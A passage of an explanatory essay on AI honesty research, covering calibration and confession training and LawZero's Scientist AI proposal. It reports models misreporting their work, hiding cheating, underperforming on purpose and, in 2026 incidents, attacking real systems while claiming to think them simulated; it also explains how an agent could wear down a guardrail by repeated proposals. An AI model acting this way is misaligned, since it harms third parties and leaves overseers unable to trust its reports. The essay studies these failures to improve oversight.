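| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues estimated what the assistant believed by asking it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recording the probability it gave to each answer. Their index of indifference is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between these beliefs and the claims. It is 0 if the claims perfectly follow or perfectly reverse the beliefs, and 1 if the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29. They conclude that the model had mainly become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, rather than confused about it.

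This is good evidence that training changed the reports more than the beliefs, though the measure of belief is an answer from the trained model that nobody checked for coherence or use. Like the MASK benchmark, the index would also not detect a change that moved a belief and a claim together. The models are small and old by current standards. False claims increased most where the data were uninformative, and a convenient belief could also form most easily there, because no evidence contradicts it.

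Comparing claims with beliefs also misses statements that are true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Liang and colleagues found that models made more of these statements after training, and that each one harmed customers' choices nearly twice as much as before.

Training also affects models' written reasoning, which might otherwise seem a better guide to what they believe. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that when instructions conflict with behavior that reinforcement learning has rewarded, models increasingly produce reasoning that justifies the behavior. Google reported in October 2026 that accidentally penalizing a model for shortcuts in its written reasoning made it mention shortcuts less often, but Google did not show that the model took fewer.

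### Grading that makes guessing pay

Rewards can encourage overconfidence even when they don't come from human approval. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a random guess at someone's birthday earns more on average (1/365 of a point) than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" is never the best choice under this grading, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave it no credit. Developers who use such scores to choose models therefore favor ones that guess.

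Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only if the model's credence *p* is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 0.5, an error loses 1 point, so a model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers. With a threshold of 0.9, an error loses 9 points and the same model's expected score is −1, so it should say that it doesn't know. The size of the penalty affects whether the model should answer, but gives it no reason to change its credence.

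A single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. Varying the threshold across questions shows more, and in effect grades the model's credence by a proper scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues want the established tests to adopt this grading, because developers would give less weight to a few separate honesty tests. But a model could learn when to answer and still be unable to say how confident it is.

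### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues reward the stated confidence itself. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q*. It earns 1 point if the answer is correct, minus the Brier penalty for *q*. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

A model that is right with probability *p* maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². If it is right 60% of the time, its expected reward is 0.36 when it states 60% confidence and only 0.20 when it claims certainty. If its accuracy improves to 80% and it reports that honestly, its expected reward rises to 0.64, so both honesty and competence increase the reward.

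The Brier penalty alone would not be enough, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Like any forecaster that can influence the outcome, it would gain by making the outcome easy to predict. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration had this flaw. Adding a point for correctness removes the flaw under the Brier rule but not under the logarithmic rule, where penalties can be larger. A deliberately wrong answer would still score higher on average under the logarithmic rule than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

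Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing none, one or both of the passages needed to answer each question. It was nearly as accurate as the model trained only on correctness (62.1% against 63.0%) and far better calibrated. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the new reward, since telling the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

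The errors on other sets are still large. On unfamiliar questions, the model's stated confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1, which is incoherent. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of rewards and also draws on the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

A bigger limit is that the formula depends on how accurate the grader is. If "correct" means that a person approved of the answer, the model learns to predict approval, and it can be perfectly calibrated about approval while telling people what they want to hear.

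### Making suggestions useless

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to make a model's answers independent of what other people supposedly think. In their opening example, a model correctly says that the Great Wall of China isn't visible from space, but changes its answer when told, falsely, that most people disagree. When untrained models followed such suggestions, they had usually worked out the right answer first.

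The method attaches a suggestion such as "90% of people choose B" to every training question. The suggestion supports the correct answer half the time and a wrong one half the time, so a model can't become more accurate by following or opposing it. Correct answers earn a point. If the suggestion is wrong, the model gets a bonus for answering correctly or an equal penalty for following it. If the suggestion is right, the model gets a penalty for answering wrongly but no bonus for agreeing.

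Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way and tested it on subjects that it hadn't trained on.

| What accompanied the question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A majority for the wrong answer | 70.1% | 83.3% |
| A majority for the right answer | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| An expert claim for the wrong answer | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Irrelevant information favoring the wrong answer | 45.9% | 85.0% |

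The model trained only on claims about majorities, so the last two rows show that the training carried over to other kinds of suggestion. It didn't help with the order of the options. When the correct answer came second, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9%.

The balance between right and wrong suggestions mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained a model only on wrong suggestions, it learned to reject suggestions in general and changed its answer more often when the majority was right. They also trained a model to imitate examples of independent reasoning. In a sample of 50 responses from this model, 89% included a claim of independent thinking, but only 12% used any knowledge of the subject.

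Balanced suggestions say nothing about the truth, but the bonuses and penalties can still tilt the model's choice. On a question with two options, let *a* be the bonus or penalty when the suggestion is wrong and *b* the penalty for rejecting a right one. A model with credence *c* that the suggested answer is right does best to follow the suggestion only if

$$c\,(1+b)>(1-c)(1+2a)$$

The turning point is at 0.5 only if *b* is twice *a*. If both are 0.5, it is about 0.57, so the model should reject suggestions that it thinks have a probability between 0.5 and about 0.57 of being right. The results for right suggestions don't suggest a strong bias toward rejection, but a designer can avoid this bias by setting the penalties so that *b* is twice *a*.

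Outside the training set, majorities and experts are often right, so their opinions can be evidence. Wang and colleagues report that their model doesn't reject legitimate authority, though they want broader tests of this. Their experiments used artificial suggestions, multiple-choice questions and models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Separately rewarded confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to report on its own answers. After answering, the model is asked to list the instructions it should have followed and to say whether it followed them and what it was unsure about. A separate judge scores this report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on the task can therefore admit it without losing any of that reward.

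OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran tests designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. How reassuring this is depends on how often it broke them. If it did so in 20% of cases, for example, it failed to admit about 22% of its violations.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually the easiest way for a model to earn the reward for its confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating is more likely to earn the task reward. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time. But if the model can show exactly how it cheated, the judge will probably accept an honest confession more often than that.

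OpenAI checked this with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to label them with false word counts. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, yet confessions scored by the same judge became more accurate. By the end, the model reported nearly all of its failures in its confessions.

The argument fails if the judge believes most denials. If a denial succeeds 95% of the time, an honest confession has to succeed even more often, which is unlikely when the judge can't verify what happened. In a test of deliberate underperformance, Barak and colleagues also found fewer full admissions after training. They attribute most of the drop to borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. A model may also confess honestly to what it was asked about but leave out problems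 that nobody thought to ask about.

Confessions also depend on the model's beliefs about its own conduct. OpenAI found that nearly all failures to confess came from genuine confusion, such as when the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. If training had given a model the convenient belief that its shortcut was allowed, it could honestly report that it had done nothing wrong. Rewarding the answer and the confession separately doesn't prevent this. Both come from the same network, so the reward for the answer can still change the beliefs that the model reports when it confesses. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in the shared network, because it lets the model draw on the internal activity behind its answer when it confesses.

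### Models that discounted the evidence

Several cybersecurity tests in 2026 show how difficult it is to identify a convenient belief. Anthropic's Claude models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they gained access to real outside systems. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and said the models appeared to have believed their targets were simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation, because the explanation had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless.

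There are three possible explanations, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | If the evidence that the target is real becomes clearer | If the model judges the same evidence with no task to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading instructions | It stops | It reaches the same conclusion |
| Convenient belief | It finds new reasons for doubt | It recognizes the target as real more often |
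| Disregard for harm | It continues even if it accepts the evidence | Its conclusion has little effect on what it does |

The original actions alone can't distinguish these explanations, so Anthropic edited the evidence shown to the models and reran them from points in the records.

Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying case, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its behavior. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It had also noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. Its behavior looks more like disregard for harm than a mistake about the facts.

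Other evidence suggests that the model's belief was also convenient. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognize a real system when Anthropic showed them individual results from the incident. But these copies didn't see the earlier context, so they may have done better partly because nobody had told them that they were in a simulation. A cleaner test would keep the misleading instructions and remove only the task.

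The model may not have believed everything it said. It admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers, and analyses of its internal activity weakly suggest that it was sometimes less sure than it sounded. If so, some of its claims about a simulation were dishonest rather than sincere beliefs that happened to be convenient.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted it to proceed. It was much less likely to continue when Anthropic added signs that it had no permission, so the mistaken belief affected its behavior. It was still reckless not to check. An internal research model did test whether its surroundings were real, but wrongly concluded that it was using a copy of the whole internet. It stopped once it realized its mistake, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran it.

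The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied a separate incident involving Mythos 5 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gives models internet access in such tests, so an accidental connection can't account for the behavior. If a model keeps attacking after someone tells it that its target is a real, unrelated person, but agrees in a separate conversation that attacking would be harmful, it can recognize the harm but doesn't act on that recognition. The recognition would then fail Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, which requires a belief to guide action. However, the model might still hold a convenient belief that the warning is part of a test.

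Disregard for possible harm seems to best explain most of what Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's exercise, and biased reasoning seems to have made it easier to continue. Suppose a model gives weight *g* to finishing the task and weight *h* to avoiding harm to a real victim, and has credence *r* that the victim is real. It continues when *rh* is less than *g*. A model that continues at a credence of 0.7 must therefore treat the harm as less than about 1.4 times as important as the task. More accurate beliefs would stop such a model only if they raised its credence above *g*/*h*, and they would never stop a model that cared more about the task than about the harm.

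Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in its training. It found biased reasoning in records of reinforcement learning, but the rate didn't rise as training went on, and more alignment training reduced it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. Since this was true, the result is weak evidence about what they would do to a real target.

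## Predictors trained without regard to the consequences of their answers

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio blames behavior like this on both stages of training. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he points out that pretraining teaches a model to imitate text whose writers were pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for results and for people's approval, which is often easier to win with flattery than with the truth. He warns that such behavior could get worse as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train them.

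Yoshua Bengio's alternative to goal-directed agents is the Scientist AI, which is designed to estimate how likely statements are to be true, without any goal for what people do with the estimates. He and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. In 2026, he and colleagues published a more detailed design and a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous version of it.

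### Separating claims from facts

The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. Language models instead compute probabilities for the next piece of text, so a claim that people often repeat can get a high probability even if it is false.

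To avoid this, the developers convert the training text into two kinds of records. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a "communication act", which records who said something, where and when. For example, one such record might be that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true because the website did state this. Whether the Earth accelerates upward is a separate, hidden variable, and the Predictor has to infer its probability.

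Suppose an advertiser and a laboratory both state that a drug works. The advertiser would say so with probability 0.9 if the drug works and 0.8 if it doesn't, while the laboratory would say so with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.1 if it doesn't. Starting from a credence of 0.5, Bayes' rule gives 0.53 after the advertiser's claim alone and 0.90 after the laboratory's alone. A model that only learns to continue text is trained on the same sentence in both cases, even though the two claims support different credences.

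The target for the Predictor's training is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x, D_n)$$

Here *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context, *D*ₙ is a fixed dataset of *n* records, and *P*₀ is a prior over causal models of the world that favors models with short descriptions. Training minimizes a loss that is zero only when all the Predictor's answers equal the posterior. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, but more computing power brings the Predictor closer to it. More data should also bring the posterior itself closer to the truth.

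A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes hidden causes. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will close tomorrow, and the Explainer proposes that the bridge is damaged. If the Predictor gives damage a probability of 0.2, and closure a probability of 0.9 with damage and 0.05 without it, the implied probability of closure is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. If the Predictor's direct answer were 0.6, the inconsistency would add to its loss. Whenever a record contains someone's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of the claim among the possible causes. The Predictor therefore gets practice in judging whether claims are true, even in fields where the data contain only claims.

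Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually be the best explanation for claims. If a drug works, that one fact can explain journal articles, prescriptions and recoveries, whereas a theory about what people say would have to account for each separately. This is plausible for drugs, but if everyone in a field learned the same mistake from one textbook, the textbook may explain their claims just as well. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the conversion of text into records must achieve, but they don't give an algorithm for it.

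### Code that can withhold an answer

Ordinary code, called the scaffold, surrounds the Predictor and contains any goals the whole system needs. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

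If *H* is the harm and *q* the answer, the scaffold withholds *q* when

$$\text{logit}\,Q(H\mid \text{release } q)-\text{logit}\,Q(H\mid \text{release nothing})\;\ge\;\alpha$$

where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) is the log-odds of a probability *p*. This measures relative change when the probabilities are small. With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold would withhold an answer that raised a risk from one in a million to two in a million, because that adds 0.69. It would release an answer that raised a risk from 50% to 60%, which adds only 0.41. A designer could prevent this by also limiting the absolute increase.

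### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training never rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its deployed answers cause. This rule applies to the loss, the weight updates and the choice of which saved version to deploy. It rules out using good consequences as well as bad ones, and even accuracy if developers measure it after deployment. LawZero gives the example of someone who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. If training scores only predictions about a fixed dataset, a predictor can't improve its score by influencing future events in this way.

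The Predictor must still forecast the effects of its answers, because otherwise the scaffold couldn't check the answers for harm. Training penalizes it if its forecasts of those effects differ from the posterior, but not for causing the effects. The state standard for beliefs makes the same distinction.

This informal rule restricts what the training code may contain. Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition, which asks whether anything changes when we swap the labels of equally likely futures. Let σ be a relabeling that changes neither the past nor any prior probability. A predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if, for all such relabelings,

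$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid \sigma x)$$

Suppose a coin toss next year will decide whether a depot opens in the north or the south, and nothing in the past favors either. An invariant predictor must give the two locations the same probability. Applying a relabeling σ to every question that a predictor *Q* answers gives the predictor σ*Q*. A loss is invariant if it scores *Q* and σ*Q* equally, and a training process is invariant if it is as likely to turn σ*Q* into σ*Q*′ as to turn *Q* into *Q*′.

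A loss that rewards outcomes fails this test. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but the first one's answers make a northern depot more likely and the second one's make a southern depot more likely. If the loss favors the first predictor for this reason, swapping north and south makes it favor the second, so the loss depends on the labels. The posterior passes because it depends only on the prior and the dataset, and the relabeling changes neither. But a predictor that answers 0.5 to every question also passes, so invariance doesn't ensure accuracy, which has to come from the loss.

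### The random walk

An example shows how much steering the symmetry prevents. A counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right. If the published probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, it becomes the true probability. Every forecast in this range is therefore accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't prevent the predictor from steering the counter. An ordinary Brier score would even encourage steering, because the expected penalty is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 but only 0.19 for a forecast of 0.25 or 0.75.

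The relevant relabeling swaps left and right. An invariant predictor must satisfy

$$Q(\text{right}\mid z)=1-Q(\text{right}\mid -z)$$

where *z* is the counter's position. The table shows the probability of a step to the right under three policies.

| Position | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering toward 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Its mirror image, steering toward −2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
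| Steering toward 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

No invariant predictor steers the counter toward 2, or toward any other single target except 0, because steering toward such a target differs from its mirror image. Steering toward 0 is its own mirror image, so an invariant predictor can do it. If the forecasts were always 0.5, the counter would on average be about 8 steps from 0 after 100 steps. When the predictor steers toward 0, the counter spends about 78% of its time at −1, 0 or 1. The symmetry also allows a predictor to push the counter away from 0 on both sides.

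The protection is stronger if no position is special. In a second version, the positions form a circle and the counter starts at a random one. An invariant predictor then can't steer toward any particular position, because every position has equally likely counterparts. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection's strength depends on how many such counterparts an outcome has, but they don't analyze this for real harms. A depot in one of two similar towns has an obvious counterpart in the other. The outcome "this predictor stays in use" probably has none, because going out of use is not equally likely and has different effects, so it may be more like 0 than like 2.

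The paper also requires only the training process to be invariant, since a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make some lopsided errors. An invariant process can therefore still produce a predictor that steers toward 2, as long as mirrored starting weights would be just as likely to produce one that steers toward −2. This symmetry rules out a systematic preference for either target, but it doesn't show that steering is rare.

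### Learning from the past before predicting the future

One way to follow the informal rule is to split the loss into two parts:

$$J=J_{past}(Q_{past};D_n)+J_{future}(Q_{future};\text{sg}(Q_{past}))$$

The first part fits the Predictor's beliefs about the past, including hidden causes, to the dataset. The second makes its forecasts agree with those beliefs. Here sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means the training program treats the beliefs about the past as constants when it calculates the second part's gradient. Dreamer similarly blocks the gradient from imagined reward to its world model.

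Suppose the delivery planner believes the roads were clear on a share *w* of past mornings and forecasts clear roads tomorrow with probability *v*. The share in the records is 0.6, and the loss is (*w* − 0.6)² + (*v* − *w*)². If a preference for good news holds *v* at 0.9, ordinary training moves *w* to 0.75, distorting the planner's belief about the past to fit its forecast. With the stop-gradient, *w* stays at 0.6. The mismatch between *v* and *w* remains in the loss but can correct only the forecast.

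This works only if the laws that governed the past also govern the future, which Bengio and colleagues state as a requirement. They haven't yet shown that this loss satisfies the formal symmetry. Using one network for both kinds of answers also creates a practical problem. The stop-gradient keeps the second part from adjusting *w* directly, but training on the forecasts still changes weights that the network uses to represent the past.

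### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Training might pass through a dangerous predictor, or stop at one, before it reaches the posterior. To bound the chance of this, Bengio and colleagues choose a harmful event, such as the system's escape from human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the event by more than a set limit, compared with never giving an answer. They then group predictors into narrow bands of similar loss and prove that, at any step of training,

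$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\;\le\; C\times R$$

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The bound holds because training leaves each band with at most *C* times its original share of dangerous predictors. No band's share can therefore exceed *C* × *R*, and neither can the average over all bands. The same proof works for any property of predictors, so the bound is informative only if both *C* and *R* are small.

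| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R* | Proved, if *C* is finite |
| *R* is small | Supported by informal arguments |
| *C* is small | Assumed, with consequence-invariance as a reason |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior | Assumed |
| A guardrail that used the exact posterior would keep the whole deployment safe | Assumed |

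The argument that *R* is small applies to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. In one example, the Predictor checks a chatbot's messages to its users. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 bad messages to each. If predictors made each error independently with probability 0.01, the fraction of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

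An appendix supports this with geometry. Imagine that a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space of *d* dimensions, only *m* of which matter for the harm. The chance that at least a share *v* of the squared error falls in those *m* dimensions is at most

$$\exp\left[-\frac d2\left(v\ln\frac{v}{m/d}+(1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right]$$

for any *v* above *m*/*d*. With 1,000 dimensions, 10 of which matter, we would expect 1% of the error to fall in those 10. The chance that 10% does is below 10⁻³¹.

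Real networks don't spread their errors this evenly. Suppose 1% of the predictors in a band have the same blind spot, such as treating gradual manipulation as harmless. Each of them would make all 10,000 errors, so *R* would be at least 0.01. Bengio and colleagues present the chatbot example as an illustration, and they note that the geometric bound weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that barely change the loss. I see no reason to think such directions are rare, since a single mistaken generalization can affect thousands of answers.

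Their case for a small *C* is that consequence-invariant training gives no signal toward dangerous predictors, so any concentration on them would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something that training does respond to. This seems right, but nobody can calculate either factor. Testers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

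The guardrail assumption also matters because risks that look acceptable one at a time can add up. If each answer adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a harm, and these effects are additive, 1,000 answers raise the probability of that harm from one in 10,000 to about 69%.

### Hidden optimizers and unspoken knowledge

A network might contain a hidden optimizer, which pursues its own goal and answers accurately in training only because accuracy is rewarded. If it gives the same answers as an honest predictor, the two have the same loss. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden optimizer can do harm only through its answers. To do so, it would have to underestimate danger across many questions, and those errors would raise its loss because their training requirements include questions about harm. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a hidden optimizer to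 carry out a plan.

The reply addresses a hidden optimizer that misbehaves on questions like those in training. It is weaker against one that responds to a rare feature of real use, because the limited set of training questions may never include that feature. A lack of memory also doesn't prevent coordination, since the same weights answer every question.

The network might also represent a danger internally without ever expressing it in words. Researchers call getting such information out "eliciting latent knowledge". The Scientist AI's explanations help because they have to contribute to its probabilities, so the Explainer can't attach a plausible story to an answer reached in some other way. According to the summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the system "may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie".

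This distinction helps a guardrail only if missing knowledge shows up as uncertainty. Suppose the Predictor fails to express what it has learned about a poison. If it still gives harm a probability of 0.3, the scaffold will withhold the answer, but at 0.001 the omission is as dangerous as a lie. Bengio and colleagues prove that confident errors of this kind become rare with enough training, but their proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people ask.

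### Self-fulfilling answers and slanted data

The design treats publishing an answer as an action whose effects the Predictor can forecast. The scaffold looks for a fixed point, an answer that the Predictor would still give after counting the effect of publishing it. If there are several, the scaffold chooses among them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as picking the one with the least predicted harm. In the bank-run example, this rule would select the forecast of 0.1 over 0.6 and 0.9. The system as a whole then has a preference about the bank, but its developers chose that preference openly. If there is no fixed point, the scaffold picks an answer that comes close to being one. Heitzig's objection to rules of this kind still partly applies, because the scaffold relies on the Predictor's estimates of how people would react.

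An honest posterior can also be badly wrong if the prior or the data are slanted. Suppose the roads are clear on 60% of mornings, but a firm is twice as likely to keep a record of a clear morning as of any other. Clear mornings will then make up 75% of the records it keeps. The Scientist AI's causal models include the process that selected the data, so a predictor that learned about the firm's habit could recover the true 60%. Without evidence of the habit beyond the records themselves, it would answer 75%.

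Converting text into records offers some protection against deliberate manipulation, since a planted falsehood counts only as evidence that someone wrote it. But an attacker who planted many consistent claims or interfered with the conversion could still mislead the Predictor. A prior that favors short descriptions also isn't necessarily neutral, because a description's length depends on the language it is written in. Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior is neutral and that nobody chose the data to steer the Predictor, and their argument doesn't cover attacks on either.

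### Later training runs and the choice of design

The fixed dataset prevents feedback only within a single training run. Developers may record the results of deployment and include them in the next run's data, so the Predictor's answers can affect what its successors learn. No run rewards the Predictor for this influence, but repeated retraining can converge on a self-fulfilling forecast, as it did in the bank-run example.

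The Scientist AI can do better than simple retraining because its data include the published forecasts. If those forecasts have varied, a later version can learn that bank runs tend to follow high forecasts, and the scaffold can take this into account. But if every past forecast was 0.9, the data contain no direct evidence about what would have happened after a forecast of 0.1. The Predictor might also reach the same self-fulfilling answer without any retraining, because predicting next year's bank runs requires predicting what its successors will publish.

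Selection can also happen outside training. The rules forbid choosing among saved versions by their results after deployment, but a company still decides which products to keep, and customers decide which to buy. The safety bound suggests that the risk from this selection depends on how many predictors there are to choose from. Suppose each training run has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a dangerous predictor. If a company trains 1,000 and keeps the most profitable, the chance that it keeps a dangerous one is at most one in a million, because it can't choose a dangerous predictor unless at least one of the 1,000 is dangerous.

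Selection therefore has limited power to find something extremely rare, unless the company repeats it over many generations, starting each from the previous winner. It is much better at finding common flaws. If half of the predictors slightly favor answers that customers like, a company choosing among ten will almost always have at least one that does, and the biased predictors will sell better. The safety bound doesn't address this mild bias, which would be enough to make a world model dishonest.

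### The agent around the predictor

Most developers want systems that act. Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in April 2026 that an honest predictor could first serve as a guardrail for existing agents, by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm. It could later become the basis of an agent, which would use it to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal. He believes that the same kind of mathematics can give this agent similar guarantees, but the 2026 paper on the Predictor does not cover agents built on it.

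That gap matters because an agent can supply the coordination that the safety argument assumes is missing. Suppose every plan an untrusted agent proposes has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and the guardrail should reject them all. If the guardrail independently has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each plan, an agent that keeps proposing new plans has a 63% chance of getting one approved within 100 attempts. The Predictor has no hidden goal here, and its errors are honest and uncoordinated, a kind of error the paper explicitly excludes. The agent only has to search for these errors, as a planner exploits the errors in its world model. Limiting the number of attempts, or treating repeated rejections as a warning, would help.

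The Scientist AI can learn about causes without acting, because its data can include the results of other people's experiments. The scaffold can also run searches or simulations. Bengio and colleagues allow these if the results enter only as information and any learned component that chooses the searches is rewarded for better predictions rather than for changes in the world. This restriction keeps the Predictor disinterested, but may also slow its learning compared with a system that can experiment freely.

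### What LawZero has tested so far

The 2026 paper on the Predictor reports no experiments with a trained Scientist AI. LawZero's *Research* page lists one experimental study, which found that existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when someone has disturbed their internal activity. This finding is relevant to whether models can tell that they are in training, but the study doesn't test the Scientist AI's data or loss.

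LawZero (2026) plans to train and evaluate the main components at scale using computing resources that Nvidia donated in July 2026. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Wiblin notes that critics doubt whether the approach will be as sound in practice as in theory, and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. A model as large as the leading ones would cost billions of dollars, but LawZero had raised only about $35 million from donors by the time of the interview. Wiblin was also skeptical of Bengio's suggestion that the Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, because companies would then have reason to invest in it. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods.

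Smaller experiments could test parts of the proposal sooner. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether a model answers "X is true" differently from "someone claimed X", and whether its answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations. They would not start the real Predictor from a pretrained language model, but they think retraining one on their data and loss could provide some evidence. An experiment on the random walk would also take little compute. Researchers could train many small predictors from mirrored starting weights, reward some of them for where the counter ends up, and compare how often each group steers toward 2, −2 and 0.
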